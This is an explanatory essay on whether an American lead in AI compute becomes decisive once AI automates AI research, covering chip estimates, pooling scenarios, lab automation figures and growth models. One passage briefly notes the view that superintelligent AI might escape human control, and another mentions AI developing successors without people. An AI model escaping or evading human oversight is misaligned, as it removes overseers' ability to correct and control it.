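# Does a Lead in Computing Power Become Decisive Once AI Research Is Automated?

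## What a compute lead at the start of automated AI research means

AI companies use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. If AI comes to do nearly all of that work, the number of researchers a company employs will no longer determine how fast it progresses. Compute, the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems, will matter more, because automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. The United States has far more compute than any other country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were there as of May 2025.

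Analysts disagree about how much a compute lead is worth once AI does the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the strongest version of this view, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect progress to compound after AI takes over the research, so that even a small lead will keep growing and become insurmountable.

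Others expect rivals to stay close. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay presenting a RAND report on the same idea, traces much of that expectation to January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model. Despite American export controls, DeepSeek appeared to match the best American models through efficiency, at a fraction of the cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a different case for the follower, based on how Chinese strategists might reason. They would accept about ten years of inferior compute, keep their models only one or two years behind by using smuggled chips and stolen technology, and put their weaker AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than America does.

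The two camps disagree more about how much the gap matters than about how large it is. The AI Futures Project forecasts that China will lag by only three to six months, but thinks the future balance of power may depend on that gap. The strategists in Astral Codex Ten's account concede a lag several times longer and still expect to win.

### Stocks, leads and takeoffs

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. An actor's compute stock is all the AI chips it owns or can use at a given moment. Its compute flow is the computing power it adds in a given period by making, buying or renting chips.

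Suppose one state has 10 million H100-equivalents and adds 5 million in a year, while its rival has 2 million and adds 3 million. The gap has grown from 8 million to 10 million, but the leader has gone from having five times the rival's compute to having three times. Which state has more compute to work with depends on the opening stock over a few months and on how much each state adds over several years.

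Onset can mean the point at which AI systems can do nearly all the coding needed to improve AI, or the point at which they can do nearly all the research. At the first milestone, an AI can turn a researcher's design for an experiment into a working program. At the second, it also chooses the experiment, interprets the result and decides what to try next. A laboratory could automate coding and still be waiting on people for ideas a year or more later, so any claim about who leads "at onset" should specify the milestone.

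Takeoff is the period from onset to AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff of six months is fast and one of ten years is slow. The AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if the explosive phase of AI progress comes only in the 2030s. That concession concerns a late onset, which gives China years to build its own chips before takeoff begins. A slow takeoff instead gives a follower time after the leader has automated its research and is already using its AI to move faster.

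A time lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A capability lead is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. If the follower is six months behind and research moves at its ordinary pace, the leader's systems are better by half a year's worth of improvement. If automation makes the leader's research ten times faster, six months produces five years' worth of improvement at the old pace. The follower may speed up just as much when it reaches the same point, in which case it is still six months behind, but for a while it faces a much stronger opponent. Much of the argument about fast and slow takeoffs arises because one side is talking about time leads and the other about capability leads.

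A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. A state that could disable every rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation would have one, even if it never struck, but a state that only won most of the export market for AI would not. RAND has coined the term "decisive economic advantage" for the economic counterpart, a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up.

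### Three feedback loops

The quickest way for automated research to accelerate is through a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better software speeds further improvement on the same chips. For example, an AI might find a training method that achieves the same ability with half the computation, freeing the other half for more automated researchers or experiments. A round of improvement could take weeks because nothing needs to be manufactured.

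AI can also improve chip technology by designing processors that do more work per dollar or per watt. This loop is slower because new designs have to be manufactured before anyone can use them. Chip production, in which AI and eventually robots build more factories, chipmaking machines and power plants, is slower still. Amadori and colleagues report that adherents of the dominance doctrine fall back on these hardware loops, arguing that if scarce compute or energy holds research back, AI may ease the constraint by speeding up the design and production of chips.

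The loops may benefit different actors. A software improvement is most useful to whoever has the most chips when it arrives. Growth in production benefits whoever can build factories and power stations quickly, which may be a different country.

### From Bostrom to *AI 2027*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term. It considered whether a single project might get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He drew an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, could be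 as decisive, because the leader would do decades of military research in that time. If takeoff is fast, he thought "mere months" might be enough.

Aschenbrenner thought China could build data centers and power plants faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. If China stole a finished automated researcher, it could start its own takeoff and might even finish first by being less cautious.

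In April 2025 the AI Futures Project turned this kind of reasoning into a dated scenario, *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. By early 2026 AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. In January 2027 a newer system, Agent-2, triples the pace. By then China has merged its leading researchers into one national effort with almost half the country's AI compute, and in February its spies copy Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. During 2027 AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. China never catches up, and stays three to six months behind through 2028.

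The authors called this speed roughly their median guess and thought events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower. In the story, AI takes a year to go from research engineer to superhuman, so their range runs from under three months to five years, which covers most of the positions in the dispute.

### The four links

A country's lead in chips becomes military or economic power only through four steps: the national stock of chips must supply one project's compute budget, that budget must speed up research, faster research must produce a lead in AI capability, and that capability must be turned into power.

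Only part of a country's computing power is available to any one company for research. Many companies share America's chips, and each divides its own among paying customers, final training runs and experiment compute, the part it spends on testing research ideas. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. It then assumed that China would gather 10 percent of world compute in one national project, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent. Under those assumptions, a fivefold national lead shrinks to a lead of one and a half to two times between the American company and the Chinese project. This is why the AI Futures Project, which thinks compute decides the race, forecast that China would lag by months rather than years.

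A compute lead can become decisive only if more compute produces faster research. The AI Futures Project modeled a case in which AI gives a laboratory a thousand times as much research talent, with each automated worker as good as the best human researchers. Progress became only 25 times faster, because the new workers had to test their ideas on the same chips. That figure is a model's forecast, and nobody has observed anything like it. The reasoning behind it is still central to the case for compute. If both sides can copy as many AI researchers as they can run, the chips needed to run them and test their ideas become the scarce input.

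Faster research produces a lead in capability only if the results stay with the leader long enough. The AI Futures Project itself describes algorithmic secrets as leaky. Competitors read papers and model documentation, hire each other's staff and learn from using each other's models. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the same ability. And if progress reaches a limit that no amount of research can raise for a time, the follower can catch up while the leader is stuck there.

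Greater AI capability does not necessarily bring power over other states. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce weapons that let one state prevail over all the others. Someone who holds that view can accept the whole argument about chips and research speed and still deny that the leader will dominate. The dominance doctrine also assumes that the leader keeps control of its own systems, whereas people who expect superintelligent AI to escape human control think no state would win.

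### How far automation had come by November 2026

Most of what the public knows about how close AI research is to being automated comes from the AI laboratories themselves. Coding is further along than research. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own development, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code entering its production codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress, and the real gain in productivity was unclear.

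The evidence on research is thinner. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic trial in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. After 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute, they had recovered 97 percent of the performance gap that defined the task. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. The trial covered only one problem, with a score the agents could work toward, and did not test the separate skill of choosing which problems deserve the effort. Anthropic tested a closer skill by asking Claude to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. In November 2025, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time.

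In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. The share had been under 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent of the work and had full autonomy over none of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree of categories. One set of Claude models investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Because Anthropic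 used Claude to grade Claude's role, the index should carry less weight than its precision suggests.

OpenAI announced the same month in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" toward its next goal, an AI researcher by March 2028.

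On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a partial outside check. It had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to the Indian Express, METR's main result was that Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty, and said the true overall acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as fast.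 METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Even the factor of two is uncertain. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to a blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

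Anthropic's formal position has also changed. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. On November 9, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people.

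By the definition used here, onset had not arrived in November 2026, at least at Anthropic, where people still directed the research. But the early part of *AI 2027* no longer looks far-fetched. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's multipliers count only better algorithms, though, while METR measured all improvement, including gains from more compute. *AI 2027* assumes that algorithms supply about half of progress. If so, doubling the overall rate of progress while compute grows at its old rate requires algorithmic progress to become three times as fast, as it does with Agent-2 in January 2027. METR's full range is consistent with algorithmic progress anywhere from 1.6 to 5 times as fast, and AI did not cause all of the speedup.

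Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is also relevant to the compute dispute. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing that disclosure "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He evidently believes that part of Anthropic's lead is knowledge that a competitor could use on its own chips.

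## How large the compute lead is and how much of it reaches one project

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5 percent to about 14 percent. Much of the spread comes from whether chips are counted by location, ownership or access. An Nvidia chip in Johor, Malaysia, that belongs to a Singaporean data center company and trains models for a Beijing laboratory would count toward Malaysia by location, Singapore by ownership and China by access. Access matters most for the speed of research, because a rented chip runs an experiment as well as an owned one. Location and ownership matter more in a crisis, when a government might seize chips or cut off foreign customers.

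### Location, ownership and access

The broadest count by location comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI. It used customs records and domestic production data to trace where chips ended up. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which gives the United States a lead of roughly seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports similar shares for the previous year, 77 percent and 12 percent, but it also puts US capacity at "roughly 10 times" China's, which those shares do not support.

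Customs data capture chips that cross a border legally, even if no analyst finds the data centers that house them. The other common method, listing known data centers, can miss these chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such a list as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about Chinese computing infrastructure is hard to get.

China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies owned a little over one million. These figures exclude smuggled chips and foreign compute that Chinese companies rent. They also cover only five chipmakers (Nvidia, Google,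 AMD, Huawei and Amazon), so they omit the processors that Alibaba designs for itself.

Smuggling explains most of the difference between the two shares. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the volume of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with a database of chips that indictments and investigative journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. The paper discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations and scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by the volume each seemed to handle, which gives about 700,000. Blending the two estimates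 produces a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Both methods rely on press investigations and share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which the researchers guessed was 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the gap of about $3 billion would represent around 170,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. A total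 in the hundreds of thousands therefore seems likely, but the upper end of the interval is much harder to support.

Epoch AI put China's legal purchases and domestic production at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, or 9 percent of the world's compute, close to the 10 percent in the location data.

China can also use rented foreign compute. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to add up every route by which China gets compute. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be 14 percent of Epoch's world total, though ChinaTalk calls it about an eighth. A colleague who hadn't seen this estimate worked backward from how much compute Chinese models need and reached nearly the same number. Legal purchases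 of foreign chips were the best-documented part, at just over 460,000. ChinaTalk was much less sure about smuggling and remote access, and said it was confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published a later and larger estimate of China's chip supply. ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying a South China Morning Post report, gives the figures as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Foreign cloud services supply about 1 million of these in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2027. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* gives a consistent breakdown, with remote access making up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth.

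ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts remote access at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, down from more than a third in its April estimate. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, rented chips make up a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If 1.2 million is a fifth of China's total compute, the total is about 6 million, well above the Institute for Progress figure.

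The Institute for Progress's 2027 forecast now looks too high because in November Washington restricted Chinese access to foreign clouds, as the institute had urged when it made the forecast. Data centers outside the United States now need a license to give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of advanced chips. Some existing operators have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had already begun to impose a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. If China lost all its rented compute and replaced none of it, the forecast would drop from 8.8 million to 6 million.

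Expressing the 2026 figures as shares requires an estimate of the world total at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million, so the world added about 13 million that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the world would add roughly 33 million in 2026 and end the year with about 53 million. China's 4.6 to 6 million would be 9 to 11 percent of that total. If the American share is still 72 percent, the United States would have about 38 million, six to eight times what China can use.

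Some sources give much larger ratios. ServerNews reports a figure from the Institute for Progress that gives the United States a 16-fold advantage in compute for training AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes this as 16 times "China's AI computing power". The figure cannot describe total compute, because 16 times China's stock of 4.6 million is 74 million, more than the world has. The Institute for Progress has also calculated a 31-fold advantage, but only for new compute obtained in 2026, and only if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. China would keep the chips it already has, so the ratio of total compute would move only gradually toward the ratio of new compute.

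All these totals are in H100-equivalents, which are a crude unit. Analysts convert a chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. This ignores memory, networking and software. ChinaTalk gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 may be better than an H100 at running a trained model because of its high memory bandwidth. China may therefore be able to run more AI workers than its total suggests, although the H20 is less useful for training. The rated speed of Huawei's chips, by contrast, may overstate what they do in practice.

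### From national totals to single companies

No American company controls close to 38 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

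Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of the leading laboratories could use at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts of power, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The three together had 20 to 30 percent of the compute in operation, and OpenAI alone had 10 to 15 percent. These ranges are wide because nobody knows how long it takes to put new chips into operation after they are sold. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, 16 million were running if the delay is three months, and 12 million if it is six.

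An AI laboratory may get only part of the compute its parent company owns. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and more than China could use from all sources in ChinaTalk's central estimate for April. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with internal uses such as choosing what content and ads people see. Epoch AI could not tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, even though Google owned three times what OpenAI rented. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought roughly half of its compute served its recommendation systems. All five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's compute.

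China's compute is split up too, and its smaller laboratories get very little. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the well-known Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The large conglomerates have more, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have reportedly stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips. But even Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

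As long as companies in both countries work separately, the gap in computing power between two laboratories can be larger than the gap between the countries.

### Customers, training runs and experiments

Outsiders know much less about how a laboratory divides its compute among customers, final training runs and experiments than about how much it has in total. RAND says American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with far less compute can still produce a competitive one. RAND compares compute to factory equipment, since a company with fewer production lines can still build one flagship product but has less capacity to try out new ones or supply a large market. A single model that matches the American ones is therefore weak evidence that its maker can experiment at the same rate as American companies.

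Automated researchers also need chips to run on. A laboratory could take those chips from its customers, since the ones it uses to write code for a paying company can also write code for the laboratory, but it would lose income that pays for future chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. A laboratory that expected takeoff to last six months might well abandon most of its customers, but one that expected it to last five years would need to keep them or find a government willing to pay instead.

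This could narrow the American lead further. A state-funded Chinese project with no customers could use nearly all its compute for research. A commercial American laboratory with twice the compute might use half of it for research, which would give the two projects about as much research compute as each other.

### The pooling calculation with 2026 numbers

The AI Futures Project forecast a small American lead on the assumption that China would pool two-thirds of its compute while the leading American company held 15–20 percent of the world total. The assumption about the American company still looks fairly accurate. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth in 2026, compared with a threefold increase for the world. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise from 10–15 percent at the end of 2025 to 13–20 percent a year later. The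 AI Futures Project looks less accurate about China, whose share it expected to stay near 15 percent through 2027. More recent estimates are 9–11 percent.

Absolute numbers are easier to compare than these shares, because some of the shares refer to chips sold and others to chips in operation. If OpenAI quadruples its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it will have about 6.8 million at the end of 2026. The table compares that with several possible Chinese projects. The second row uses ChinaTalk's figure for large clusters, and all the others start from the Institute for Progress total of 4.6 million.

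| What the Chinese project gathers | H100-equivalents | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything China can use | 4.6 million | 1.5 times |
| All clusters big enough for frontier training | 3.6 million | 1.9 times |
| Two-thirds of what China can use | 3.1 million | 2.2 times |
| Two-thirds of what remains without rented foreign chips | 2.4 million | 2.8 times |
| One-third of what China can use | 1.5 million | 4.4 times |

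Under the AI Futures Project's assumption about pooling, the American leader would have about 2.2 times the compute of the Chinese project. That is more than the original calculation gave, but far below the six- to eightfold national lead. All these figures are imprecise. OpenAI's total is a projection, and the top of ChinaTalk's range for China in April was 1.7 times its central estimate. If the Institute for Progress figure were too low by the same factor, the advantage would fall from 2.2 to 1.3.

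How a project divides its compute between customers and research matters about as much. If OpenAI used half its compute to serve customers and the Chinese project had no customers, the two would have nearly equal compute for research, with 3.4 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 3.1 million for the Chinese project. The figure of half is illustrative, but a company that depends on customers for income could plausibly be in that position at onset.

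### Whether China could pool its chips

By December 2026 there was little sign of the merger that the AI Futures Project had expected to begin that year. The Chinese companies in the news were still competing for chips and reporting separate shortages. Alibaba's chief executive warned that its computing deficit could grow over the next two years, and Tencent's president said that its model training would slow. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million Nvidia H200s for their own data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTalk, but American officials returned the applications without action.

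RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a Chinese government program, the National Integrated Computing Network, meant to pool the resources of public and private data centers. The same report criticizes the state for allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently, so the program is weak evidence that Beijing could run a single large research effort well. Pooling would also hurt the companies that gave up their chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu) are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money, and the conglomerates need their chips for their own products.

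Even a government that could take every chip would get an awkward mixture. China has A100s that it bought before the 2022 export controls, the weaker A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold it for a year afterward, H20s, Huawei's Ascend chips, and smuggled H100s and newer B200s. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese technology companies also bought more than a million graphics cards in a year for simpler AI work.

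Combining such chips for one large training run is difficult because they have to exchange results constantly, and a slow chip or connection holds up the others. RAND estimated in 2025 that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 B200s. The larger cluster would use more energy, and engineers would have more trouble distributing the work across it. Nvidia also had networking equipment and software that Chinese suppliers could not match. Engineers have to adapt code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, before it runs on Huawei's alternative. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies still want Nvidia's cards partly because they prefer CUDA. The hardware gap may be temporary. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up in both computing power and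 data transfer, though they did not expect it to overtake Western hardware.

Some of the chips would also be hard to gather into one project. Vendors of smuggled chips told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one of 2,000. A national project would have to find and move these small batches, although the two largest alleged smuggling schemes were big enough to supply large clusters. The chips that Chinese tenants rent overseas are already in large clusters, but Beijing cannot move them. ChinaTalk finds that three data center sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The United States could easily identify a Chinese national project that depended on those three sites and shut it out.

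ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough check on the two-thirds assumption. Its model implies that about 3.6 million of China's 6 million H100-equivalents, or 60 percent, are in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. A third of that compute is rented abroad, so only 40 percent of China's total would be in large clusters that Beijing could control directly. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle. China's best laboratories may therefore rely most on the compute that a national project would find hardest to secure.

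These obstacles matter less for automated research than for one enormous training run. Thousands of small experiments can run separately, each on whatever cluster suits it, and sharing their results takes almost no bandwidth. Copies of an AI researcher can also work in different cities. The H20s could run these copies while the H800s and smuggled chips test their ideas, and only the final training run would need a single large cluster of fast, compatible chips. The two-thirds assumption is therefore optimistic for the compute China could use to train its next model, but more reasonable for its experiments. The software would still have to work on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, though AI systems that can do most of the coding would presumably make that easier.

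### What American pooling would do

The AI Futures Project assumed that the United States would barely centralize its compute. If it did centralize, the effect of Chinese pooling would quickly disappear, because the ratio between projects returns to the national ratio when both countries pool the same proportion. Two-thirds of America's 38 million H100-equivalents is about 25 million, eight times the 3.1 million that China would have if it also pooled two-thirds.

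Much less would be enough to widen the lead. If Anthropic's compute also quadrupled in 2026, a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would have about 11 million H100-equivalents, roughly three and a half times as many as the Chinese project. If Google still owns a quarter of the world's compute, it alone has about 13 million, more than four times as many as the Chinese project. Its management could direct that compute to DeepMind without a merger or government order, but would have to let down cloud customers, including Anthropic, and sacrifice some of the advertising business that pays for the chips.

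A government trying to pool American compute would have some of the same technical trouble as China's government, because the companies use different chips. Most of Google's capacity is in its own TPUs, much of Anthropic's is in Amazon's Trainium chips, and OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia. But an American effort would involve far fewer owners than a Chinese one, since five American companies hold 71 percent of the world's compute. Some of their data centers are abroad, where the host government might resist an American order.

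The market is already concentrating American compute. In 2026 Anthropic, which had more demand for compute than its competitor xAI, agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration. Both companies would run short of chips to buy well before the five years were up, and their growth would have to slow to the industry's rate.

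The pooling calculation would change even if only the first half of that projection came true. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have 40 percent of the world's compute between them in mid-2028, perhaps 20 percent each. A Chinese project that pooled two-thirds of a 10 percent share would have less than 7 percent, so each American laboratory would have three times its compute and the two together six times. The small lead between projects that the AI Futures Project describes is therefore more plausible if the automation of AI research begins in 2026 or 2027 than if it begins later, unless China increases its share of the world's chips.

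## How compute turns into progress once AI does the research

A laboratory that doubles its chips can test more ideas, but until AI can do research, it has to hire people to get more researchers to come up with those ideas. After that, it can also use the extra chips to run more copies of its best model as researchers.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Cunningham and colleagues think AI companies probably still spent much less on running such models than on staff or experiments.

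Automation also makes it harder for a country to make up for a shortage of chips with talented people. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) count a laboratory's workforce as its human researchers plus the AI copies it can run. The number of copies depends on how good the software is, how many chips can run it, and how much compute each copy needs. Suppose the leader has 1,000 human researchers and can run 700,000 copies, while the follower has 4,000 people but only a seventh of the chips, enough for 100,000 copies. The follower's fourfold advantage in people reduces the leader's advantage in total researchers only from 7 times to 6.7 times.

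The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion by a weaker argument. It assumes for the sake of argument that China has two to four times America's research talent, since China has four times the population and graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs. It argues that even 1,000 times the talent would make progress only 25 times as fast, so a factor of two to four "barely even registers". But if each doubling of talent speeds up research by the same proportion, those figures imply that four times the talent makes research 1.9 times as fast. Before onset, an advantage of that size could make up for much of a chip shortage. The advantage shrinks afterward because a few thousand people add little to hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

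### The growth equation

The standard model of automated research adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for how research drives growth. Let A be the level of a laboratory's AI software and C be the laboratory's compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measure A in units of labor, so A doubles when a software improvement is worth as much as being able to run twice as many copies on the same chips. The laboratory's research effort is A × C, because better software and more chips each give it more AI researchers.

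More research effort speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress rises with effort. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

Ideas also become harder to find as software improves, because researchers make the easy improvements first. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly this happens. Each doubling of software divides the growth rate by 2^β. Putting these parts together gives:

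growth rate of A = k · (A · C)^λ ÷ A^β = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The constant k only sets the units. Software has the exponent λ − β because better software enlarges the workforce but also leaves it with harder problems. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, doubling the chips raises software's growth rate by 41 percent, while doubling the software raises it by only 7 percent.

### Whether the software loop accelerates

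The ratio r = λ/β determines whether the software feedback loop speeds up on a fixed stock of chips. When software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If r is above 1, the first effect is larger and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time.

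Researchers can estimate r from history, because it is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Davidson and Houlden started with computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because efficient training also allows more capable models, and then to 4 to account for techniques applied after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which to find new gains. They finally cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030.

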